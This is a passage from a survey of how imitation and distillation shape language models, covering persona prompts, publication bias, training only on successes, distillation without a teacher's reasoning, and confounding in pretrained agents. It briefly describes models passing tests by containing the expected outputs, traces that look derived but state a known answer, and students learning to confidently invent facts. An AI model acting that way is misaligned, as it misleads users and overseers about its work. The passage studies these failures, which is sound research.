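Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, almost any persona improved reasoning, coding and science answers, so the claim of expertise was probably not what helped.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used requests from real conversations in which people had assigned a persona to a chatbot. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the persona and one without, and ran both on eight models. A language model judged most qualities of the responses, using the same checklists for both versions. A program checked whether the responses followed exact instructions, such as word limits and forbidden words. The table shows how much the persona changed the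 scores of five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Correct claims about the subject | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

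Personas usually made answers sound more like an expert's, but they made all eight models much worse at following exact instructions. Ji and colleagues conclude that personas also lead models to add unsupported details such as invented references, but the changes on this measure are small, and two of the eight models improved slightly. The judge scored correctness without looking anything up, so an answer may have scored well partly because it sounded expert.

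Hu and colleagues report that personas help models follow a requested format, which seems to contradict the last column. But a judge that rewards a professional layout and a program that counts words could easily score the same answer differently.

All of these tests used models that developers had already trained to answer questions well. A request for expertise narrows the range of possible authors less in such a model than in one that only predicts text, where the next author could be anybody. The tests are therefore better evidence of how useful personas are today than of whether conditioning on expertise works in principle.

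### Failures that never reach the text

Scientific papers are a large source of text about what works, but they seldom report failure. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined a random sample of articles about using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids and similar systems. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. The paper also found statistical signs that researchers had left out negative results, which suggests that the methods' success is not the only reason for this imbalance.

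A model trained on such papers might overestimate the chance that a new experiment will succeed. Few studies seem to have measured this effect directly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test with 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. A model would receive only what was known when each trial began and estimate that trial's chance of success. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

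High forecasts for trials that failed would not alone establish a bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a high chance of success to some trials that fail. Comparing the average forecast with the share of all the trials that succeeded would be more informative. Optimism could also come from later training that rewards encouraging answers, and a model may remember how a published trial ended. Training one model on the published papers and another on the same papers plus the missing failures would isolate the effect of the omissions much better.

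Code allows a more direct comparison, because some model developers publish their training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 one-line bugs that programmers had later fixed, and checked whether the buggy and fixed versions were in a large public collection of training code. Only the fix was present for 14% of the pairs, only the bug for 7%, both for 13%, and neither for 67%. They then had several models continue the code that came before each bug.

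The models reproduced the bug much more often than the fix, even when the training data contained only the fix. So a record that favours successes did not make these models produce them. A real programmer had continued the code in each prompt with a mistake, so the mistake was probably a natural continuation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also counted only exact matches, which would have missed correct code written differently.

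The models reproduced bugs most often when only the bug was in the training data. By one common measure of probability, StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix in 62% of the pairs where it had seen only the fix, and in 44% of those where it had seen only the bug. By another measure, the lowest probability of any token in the line, it preferred the fix in most pairs of both kinds. The collection of bugs also has a survivorship problem, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

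### Training language agents only on successes

Developers who use success conditioning leave out failures deliberately, whereas writers do so by habit. They fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, its own successful attempts. Russo's theorem guarantees that imitating the successes exactly will not lower the success rate, but a successful attempt can still contain bad steps.

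The simplest case is a right answer reached by unsound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts and always gets those right. In the other 60%, its reasoning is unsound and it gets the right answer only by chance.

| Type of question | Unsound attempts that are right by chance | Unsound share of all attempts | Unsound share of the attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 60% | 43% |
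| Four options | 25% | 60% | 27% |
| A number with no options given | 1% | 60% | 1.5% |

Keeping only right answers reduces the share of unsound reasoning in every row, but nearly half of the new training examples for yes-or-no questions still contain it. A second round with fresh attempts would reduce that share to 27%. Further rounds don't help if an unsound shortcut gives the right answer to every training question, because the filter removes only wrong answers. Like the clone that followed its brake light, the model then fails only when the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

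Discarding failures can also hide what caused them. Suppose an agent updates a server 1,000 times and checks the backup first in half of these runs. The update succeeds in 485 of the 500 runs with the check and 475 of the 500 without it. Runs without the check make up 49.5% of the successes, so an agent that imitates the successes will skip the check almost as often as before. They also make up 25 of the 40 failures, so a developer who keeps both sets can see that skipping the check raises the failure rate from 3% to 5%, which matters a great deal if a failed update destroys the data.

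Chance has more influence when an agent works with websites, other people or unreliable software. A web page may fail to load, for example, and pages load more often in successful attempts than in attempts overall. Russo's bound on the harm from imperfect learning then becomes √(MΔ/2), where Δ is still the excess prediction loss. M is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often successful attempts reached a situation to how often the exact success-conditioned policy will reach it. For text, M is 1, which gives the earlier bound. If half of the successes passed through a lucky situation that this policy will reach a tenth of the time, M is at least 5. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows the success rate to differ by 22 percentage points instead of 10.

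Keeping only the highest-scoring runs also introduces the problem with high return thresholds, which is that they can select for lucky risks. For instance, a trading agent trained only on its most profitable days may learn to take large risks, because the days when those risks lost money were left out.

Some results favour keeping failures, provided that labels distinguish them from successes. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling bad text usually preserved more of a model's ability than discarding it, and both the padlock model and Physical Intelligence's robots learned from failed attempts with the help of labels. None of these experiments involved a language agent on long, realistic tasks, so they don't show how much such an agent would gain.

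### Why luck matters less in mathematics and code

Much of the recent progress in training language models on their own attempts has been in mathematics and programming, where these problems are milder. A correct calculation is correct every time it is checked, and most programs give the same output whenever they run on the same input. A model can still guess an answer, but a bad method can't succeed through luck in the environment. Developers can make guessing much less effective by asking for a number instead of a yes or no, and a formal proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

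Developers who generate the attempts themselves also know how many failed on each problem, even if they train only on the successes, so they can measure the true success rate. No one can measure that rate for the firms whose failures went unreported.

However, a program can pass a short list of tests because it contains the expected outputs, and then fail on any other input. More tests, or tests the model has not seen, can expose such a program within seconds. A business plan or a medical decision usually produces one result, often years later, and it may be impossible to try again to see how much of the result was luck.

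## Training on a stronger model's answers without its reasoning or knowledge

Developers also train language models on the output of other models, which is called distillation. A teacher, usually a stronger model, answers many prompts, and a student learns to predict the answers. Those answers may leave out knowledge that the teacher used, such as a document it retrieved, the result of a program it ran, or a fact that the student never learned. They may also leave out the teacher's reasoning, which is the text it wrote before answering.

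Missing knowledge is a hidden confounder, like severity in the hospital example. A retrieved document influences both what the teacher answers and whether the answer is right, and nothing in the prompt reveals it. Reasoning is different because the teacher derives it from a prompt that the student can also read. If x is the prompt, u the hidden knowledge and z the hidden reasoning, then

missing knowledge: answer = f(x, u)

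missing reasoning: answer = f(x, z), where z = g(x)

In the second case the answer depends only on x, so the student has all the information it needs, though not the computation, and could in principle learn to produce the answer from prompts and answers alone. The teacher samples its words, so z is also partly random, but this randomness contains no further information about the subject of the question.

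### A sum, a citation and a chess move

Suppose a user asks for 4,837 × 6,291. The prompt fully determines the answer, 30,429,567, but a student model that tries to write it down immediately will probably fail, because a language model does only a limited amount of computation per token. It may succeed if it writes out the partial products first.

Suppose the user asks for a study of a rare side effect, and the teacher searches a medical database and cites a paper from it. The student is trained only on the question and the correct reference. It can't work out the volume and page numbers by reasoning about the question, so it can learn only what references look like.

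A teacher may also cite a paper from memory. Facts stored in its parameters are the same for every prompt, so a student can learn the ones its training examples mention through distillation. But the student can't learn about this paper from a thousand references to other papers, just as the padlock model couldn't use earlier games to work out digits that changed every time.

In chess, the board determines the best move, so a student that sees only the teacher's moves is missing the teacher's reasoning. This is true even if the teacher looked the position up in a table of solved endgames, because the table only stores the result of a calculation that starts from the board. But a teacher might choose a dubious move because it knows that its opponent plays badly when short of time. The student is then missing knowledge, and if it copies the move against other opponents, it will lose games the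 teacher would have won.

### How much answers alone can teach

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, treat reasoning as a fixed rule that adds one token at a time to the text. After T steps, the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the prompts and answers or the intermediate tokens too. If the rule is one of N candidates, the same number of examples is enough in both cases:

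(2/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With this many examples, the learner's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, about 14,500 examples are enough, however long the reasoning is.

The learner still has to find a rule that fits the examples, and it can't try 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Visible reasoning makes the search much easier because each intermediate token shows what the rule does in one step. Joshi and colleagues study a simple class of rules in which each new token depends on a weighted sum of the tokens before it. An algorithm can learn these rules in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the reasoning is visible, but no algorithm can do so from answers alone if a standard assumption in learning theory holds. That assumption would follow, for example, from the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

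When there are infinitely many candidate rules, hiding the reasoning can also increase the number of examples needed. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that with visible reasoning, this number need not grow with T, as long as the rules have limited flexibility in a technical sense. With answers alone, the growth depends on the class of rules and can be anything from none to proportional to T.

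These results assume that the student can represent the teacher's rule and that each prompt has a single correct answer. They don't cover a student that is too small or that lacks facts the teacher knows. They also describe the hardest cases, whereas a pretrained student already has some ability to reason.

### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested distillation from answers when many developers believed it was closing the gap with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or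 better.

However, training on the varied conversations did not improve the students' scores on any of the standard tests of knowledge, problem solving and coding, and sometimes lowered them. In a separate experiment, Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

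| Student | Without imitation | Varied conversations | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the student's. The crowd workers could easily see the style, but many lacked the expertise or time to check the facts.

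The 6,000 similar questions could have contained only a few of the test's answers, so they probably taught the students to put facts they already knew into the expected form. Gudibande and colleagues similarly think that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge from pretraining. Copying ChatGPT's style also had a benefit, since the students produced less toxic text after learning to refuse requests as ChatGPT did.

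They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require a better starting model or far more imitation data, but noted that they had tried only simple methods. Since then, developers have had better starting models, larger datasets and, in some cases, the teacher's reasoning.

### Distilling full reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced a reasoning model of that name and six smaller models distilled from it. The smaller models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and started out as Qwen and Llama models. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports, citing the model card, that the developer used 800,000 curated examples to distill them. These examples contained R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and there were about nine times as many of them as in Gudibande and colleagues' set of varied conversations.

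*Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter student on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The student solved 34% of the problems. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would almost never work, and the student must have learned much more than the teacher's style.

The comparison with 2023 does not show how much of the gain came from the reasoning traces, because the starting models and the amount of data also changed. The tests also differed, since a competition problem contains everything a solver needs except some general mathematics, while Natural Questions mostly tests recall of particular facts. Training on R1's traces can therefore make a student much better at reasoning without teaching it many new facts.

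Full traces don't help every student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that some small students did worse when trained on long traces than on short ones, or on a large teacher's traces than on a smaller teacher's. The problem was usually milder for students already specialised in mathematics and worse for base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The paper suggests that limited knowledge of the subject is part of the cause. A strong teacher may skip a step that follows from a theorem, and a student that hasn't learned the theorem can't fill it in.

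### Training on answers the student does not know

According to Gudibande and colleagues, John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg have argued that distillation can also teach a student to invent facts. Suppose the teacher knows where an obscure politician was born and the student doesn't. Training rewards the student for naming the town, which it has no way to work out. It can still reduce its average error on such questions by confidently naming a plausible town. After many similar examples, it learns to answer this way whether or not it knows.

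The teacher's knowledge is the confounder in this argument because it both caused the teacher to answer instead of admitting ignorance and made the answer correct. The student copies the decision to answer without having the knowledge that justified it, like the uninformed clone that copied a risky action. The opposite problem occurs if the student copies the teacher's admissions of ignorance and learns to say "I don't know" about things it does know.

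Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They predicted that a model will answer unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. In one experiment on multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

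They then used short factual questions and changed the training answer to "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones. The trained model answered most familiar questions correctly and said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen questions instead, how often the model said "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity. The labels therefore have to match what the student knows, and even a perfectly honest teacher will not provide such labels if it answers according to its own knowledge.

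Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the rewards favoured guessing. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options averages ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but declined when doing so scored 0.

### Invented facts and forgotten ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured a different kind of damage. They asked PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of these answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts into three levels by how reliably the model answered correctly, then fine-tuned the model on different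 mixtures of the four categories.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised all the data. The next table compares models that were each fine-tuned on a single kind of fact. The last two columns cover only questions that the original model always got right.

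| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, after memorising | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, after memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

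Memorising unknown facts made the model fail nearly half of the questions that it had always answered correctly. The most useful examples were facts that it knew but did not always produce. Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line relationship across all their mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned. Suppose half the examples are unknown to the model. If it has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones, the formula predicts an accuracy of 39.8%. Once it has learned all the facts of both kinds, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

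Gekhman and colleagues treat this loss of accuracy as a sign of hallucination (confident false statements). But a habit of guessing would not by itself explain why the model got well-known facts wrong. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such errors to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had code names such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model could learn many of them without this effect. A general habit of guessing should have caused errors with the code names too.

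Fine-tuning on unknown facts can therefore cause two problems. When asked questions it never knew how to answer, the model copies the kind of response it learned to give, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning can also interfere with facts the model did know. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly degraded what a model knew about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

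In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, removing the unknown facts from the training data prevented most of the harm without reducing performance, but then the student learns no new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* recommends penalising changes in the model's existing predictions, which let the model learn new facts and keep the old ones. Freezing some parameters also protected old facts and let the model learn the task, but not new facts.

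Even without interference, fine-tuning may be an unreliable way to add facts. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled the training data, but retrieved none of the information about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. When the missing knowledge is a document or a search result, a simpler solution is to include it in the student's prompt during both training and use. The student then learns to read this text instead of guessing what it contains.

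### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

When a text leaves out the author's reasoning, a model can try to reconstruct it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies this idea to pretraining. Human authors usually think more than they write, so the paper adds a hidden thought Z to each text X. Instead of learning only P(X), the model learns two things:

1. To infer a likely thought from the text, which is P(Z | X).
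2. To predict the thought and the text together, which is P(Z, X).

The model can then learn how an author might have got from one sentence to the next, whereas ordinary pretraining gives it only the sentences.

*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) tested a similar method on Gemma 2 9B. It continued the model's pretraining on expert texts to which a language model had added its reconstruction of the thinking behind them. Training on legal texts augmented this way also raised scores on science and mathematics questions by 4.3 points. Legal facts are unlikely to help much with those questions, so the model had probably learned something about general reasoning.

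A model can reconstruct a computation missing from a text, but not a fact that left no trace there. If an author rejected a business partner because of a private conversation, the model will invent some other reason, and training on that reason could teach it a false connection.

The reconstructing model also has access to the end of the text, which the student will not have. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the harm this can do by comparing training on reasoning that a model wrote with the answer in view against training on reasoning written without it, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Showing the answer lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Such reasoning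 looks like a derivation but depends on hidden information, and a student that imitates it will give an answer before working it out.

Checking that each trace ends with the right answer does not remove this fault, because these traces nearly always do. An instruction to derive the result before stating it recovered about two thirds of the loss. Writing the reasoning without seeing the answer avoided the loss in this test but did not improve the student, which scored 95.2 before training and 95.1 after.

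### A teacher that grades the student's attempts

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation corrects the student on its own attempts instead of the teacher's. The student writes an attempt, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *VASPO* (2026) names GKD and MiniLLM, both from 2024, as early versions.

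In the simplest case, the teacher is a stronger model that sees the same text as the student. The student gets detailed feedback on situations it actually reaches, but it may not acquire the teacher's knowledge. It can still learn to name a town when only the teacher has the knowledge to support that answer. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which are usually unavailable for closed models.

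Several methods from 2026 instead use the same model as both teacher and student, and give the teacher extra information such as a worked solution. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes one of them formally. Let s be the prompt and the student's attempt so far, z the extra information, q the teacher's probabilities and p the student's. Leaving out a technical limit on large terms, training reduces

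KL( q(a | s, z) ‖ p(a | s) )

where a is the next token. As with other hidden information, a student that doesn't see z can at best learn the teacher's average:

p(a | s) = Σ q(a | s, z) × P(z | s), summed over all values of z.

Whether a student can learn to match the teacher from its answers alone depends on whether the student lacks knowledge or reasoning. Suppose a question asks for a year, four years are equally likely given what the student knows, and the teacher's hint contains the right one. The teacher is certain each time, but the best student gives each year a probability of 25%. It still has to write one of them, and may then treat its guess as established. A mathematics problem, by contrast, determines its solution. If only one solution is reasonable, the average of the teacher's answers contains just that one, and a sufficiently capable student could match the teacher.

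The extra information can do harm even in mathematics. A teacher that can see the solution has less reason to check its work or consider other approaches, so its grades may discourage the student from doing so. *VASPO* cites studies reporting that these methods can fail for models that reason at length, when the extra information is specific to one problem, and when the teacher's probabilities are unreliable at some points in the student's attempt. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) gave the teacher six forms of reasoning for the same problems without changing whether the answer was available. Even with the same teacher material, training on different student attempts could reverse the direction of transfer, so giving the teacher a good solution is not enough. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) found that no single kind of extra information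 was always best.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) lists two ways to use the extra information without making the teacher's probabilities the student's target. A developer can train the student by reinforcement learning on its own attempts and use the better-informed view to weight each part of an attempt. Or the model can make its attempts with the extra information and then learn from the rewards they earn, which is the method the paper proposes. In both cases the student learns from rewards rather than simply trying to match a teacher that knows more than it does.

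Training can store the teacher's extra information in the student's parameters when that information stays the same from one prompt to the next. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher sees a carefully written prompt or records of past solutions, and the student learns to do as well without them. This works for general advice such as "test the code before submitting it", but it can't work for a search result that will be different next time.

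### When developers hide the reasoning

Many developers of commercial models show users only a summary of the model's reasoning or none at all, partly because full traces could help a competitor train a rival model. OpenAI named competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing the raw reasoning of its o1 model, released in 2024. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train R1.

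Hiding the teacher's reasoning makes distillation harder but does not remove all useful information. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) surveys methods for training students when the teacher's reasoning is not visible. Whether these methods can match training on full traces depends partly on how the missing steps are reconstructed, since writing reasoning with the answer already in view has drawbacks.

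Researchers can study summaries of a model's reasoning by using an open teacher, whose full reasoning is available for comparison. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), an open model condensed its own thoughts at each turn of a long task into at most two sentences. When summarizing, it saw only the thought, not the task, the action that followed or the final result. This kept it from inventing a justification for a known action, so the summaries are a fairer test of what condensed reasoning can teach.

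Answers alone can also be enough if the student does its own reasoning and a program checks the results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that strong reasoning abilities emerged in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. This was possible because the prompts contained all the information the model needed. Such training still needs some successes to start from, so a teacher's reasoning is most useful on problems that the starting model never solves. Checking answers helps much less when the student doesn't know a citation. The student could learn that its reference is wrong, but it would have to guess repeatedly to find the right one.

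## Does confounding limit agents pretrained on human behaviour?

A developer can rerun a teacher model or record its reasoning. Nobody can do that with the people whose text and recordings make up most pretraining data, so whatever those records omit may be gone for good. One sceptical argument concludes that agents built from such data face a permanent limit. It has five premises:

1. Records of human behaviour leave out many of the causes of the recorded actions.
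2. Learning to predict these records does not determine what would happen if the model took the actions itself.
3. An agent built from the model's predictions therefore makes systematic mistakes about its own actions.
4. A larger model, or more data of the same kind, does not remove the mistakes.
5. Later training does not remove them either.

Ortega and colleagues argue for the first three in their work on self-delusion. Douglas and colleagues agree and add the fourth, because they trace the mistakes to the structure of the data rather than to poor prediction.

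Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, ranks causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). In a 2018 paper, he argues that a system trained only on observed data can answer only questions about association, whatever objective it optimises. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes that paper. It also quotes Willig and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data".

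The case for a permanent limit depends on the last premise, which none of these authors defends in full. Among the main sources for that case, Ortega and colleagues say only that recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, and Douglas and colleagues argue that later training removes the mistakes.

### When the record includes the reasons

Text often records what people were thinking when they acted, which a film of highway traffic can't show. For example, if a doctor's letter explains that a patient's infection had spread, the severity of the illness is in the record and is not a hidden confounder.

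Text also describes interventions. If researchers had assigned the two drugs in the hospital example at random, their report would show that the stronger drug works better, even without a severity column. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results are still interventional data for someone who only reads about the experiment.

The prize-and-frog game shows how much a stated reason can help. Suppose half the recorded players knew which box held the prize and the other half guessed. Three quarters of the recorded choices then win, so a model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts that its own guess has a 75% chance of winning. If the guessers wrote "I had no idea, so I tried box 1", a model that starts the same way will correctly predict a 50% chance. But if it writes in the style of the players who knew, it will predict a certain win.

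People also leave out what they assume their readers know, and the reason someone gives may not be the one they acted on. The first premise is therefore true of many records but not of human text in general. Neither side of this argument has measured how often people write down the reasons they acted on.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested the second premise directly. They asked whether an agent trained only by imitation can discover a causal relationship that never occurred in its training data, if it can act for itself after training.

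Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The connections and their strengths change in every episode. For five steps, the agent can set any variable to a high or low value and see what happens to the rest. It then receives a goal, such as maximizing E, and has to choose which variable to set.

The demonstrator was a program that set each variable in turn and used the results to choose the best action for the goal. A transformer learned by behavioural cloning to predict the program's actions. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E.

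The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best action more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of the target. It also learned to choose its experiments: in a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent tested only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

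Agents did much worse if they skipped the experiments at test time, or if they could watch the variables change but not set them. The cloned policy contained a way of finding the new causal link, which the agents still had to discover by experimenting.

This is consistent with the account of self-delusion. In the frog game, the demonstrator's choice of box reveals where the prize is. Here the demonstrator began with a random variable, worked through the others in a fixed order and picked high or low at random, so its experiments revealed nothing about the hidden connections. The factor P(a | θ), which causes self-delusion, was the same for every θ and cancelled out. The demonstrator's final choice did depend on the connections, but through results the learner could also see. An imitator can therefore learn much more safely from records of people finding something out than from records of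 people who already knew it.

Explanations helped in a second set of tasks. The agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The reward depended on one of these properties, and the relevant property changed between episodes. The agent could alter an object to make it unique in one property, pick it up and see whether it earned a reward. During training it also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, and it learned less well without this task.

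In one version the rewarded object was always unique in all three properties, so the actions and rewards could not show which property mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained to predict explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture. The explanations indicated the relevant part of the scene, as a driver's gaze does in GABRIL.

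Lampinen and colleagues then gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the reward depended on two of the properties, and in the test game it depended on the third. The model could apply the strategy to the new property, most reliably when the examples included both explanations and step-by-step reasoning.

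These results refute the strong claim that passive learning can never produce useful causal strategies. They are weaker evidence about what ordinary text teaches:

- The causal systems were small and contained no loops, and the agent had few actions to choose from.
- The demonstrator experimented more systematically than most people do. When the demonstrator in Chinchilla's examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did drastically worse with texture, the property it always tested last. With texture held out, those examples never showed more than one failed experiment.
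- The researchers selected each of Chinchilla's prompts from ten candidates, using its performance on the two familiar properties.

Lampinen and colleagues also say that confounding remains a challenge, and that they expect active training to produce more robust strategies than imitation alone.

### What the agent inherits

The third premise is hard to dispute when the demonstrators did know something hidden from the agent. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader who always profits because they can tell whether a share price is about to rise or fall. As in the frog game, an agent that imitates the trades without this knowledge will choose wrongly half the time but expect a profit every time.

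The mistake can begin before the agent has done anything. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on the goal can reveal false information about a hidden fact. In the earlier example of the risky action, the informed demonstrator always succeeds on the half of occasions when that action would work, and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Among the recorded successes, the share of occasions on which the risky action would have worked is

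0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

A model asked for a success therefore acts as though the odds were 62.5%, because the request leads it to treat the situation as more favourable than it is.

An agent could avoid this confounding by treating its own choices as interventions. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the nervous system, which sends a copy of each movement command to the senses so that the brain doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. But a sequence model trained only on recorded actions and results can't make this correction by itself.

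The harm from the inherited mistake depends on what the agent sees next. The trading agent would soon see its losses, and clear enough evidence can overcome a false belief, as in the bandit whose best arm nearly always gives a reward. The premise is true of the predictor's starting point, but it doesn't imply that the agent can never recover.

### What more data can average away

The trader example also shows why more records or a larger network would not help on their own. The model correctly predicts in every record that the trader will profit, so it has no error to learn from.

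More varied data, however, can help. Lampinen and colleagues' agents never saw the same episode twice, so they had no shortage of examples. But when the researchers cut the number of possible causal structures in the training data from 1,277 to 428, the agents did worse on new structures, and with 195 they did quite poorly. Likewise, in the frog game, adding players who guessed and said they were guessing would help more than adding any number of players who knew.

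Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that a model can sometimes outperform the people it copies, contrary to a separate objection to imitation. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have produced each recorded action, a model that reproduces the learned probabilities exactly earns the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. The model may exceed that limit if it favours its most likely action. Developers control how strongly it does so with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

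Suppose every player in a set of recorded games finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. Each bad move then has a probability of 10%, so a model that plays the most likely move is always right, even though every player was wrong 60% of the time. If the players instead all choose the same bad move the other 60% of the time, the model plays that move every time and does worse than any of them.

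Voting can also combine different skills. If ten specialists each know one of ten subjects and guess among four options on the rest, each gets 32.5% of all questions right. But in every subject the right answer receives on average 32.5% of the votes and each wrong answer 22.5%, so the most likely answer is always correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, played by humans below a maximum rating. The training data included each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the players it was trained on. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly beat them at any temperature.

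| Temperature | Chose the chess engine's top move | Average estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 40.0% |

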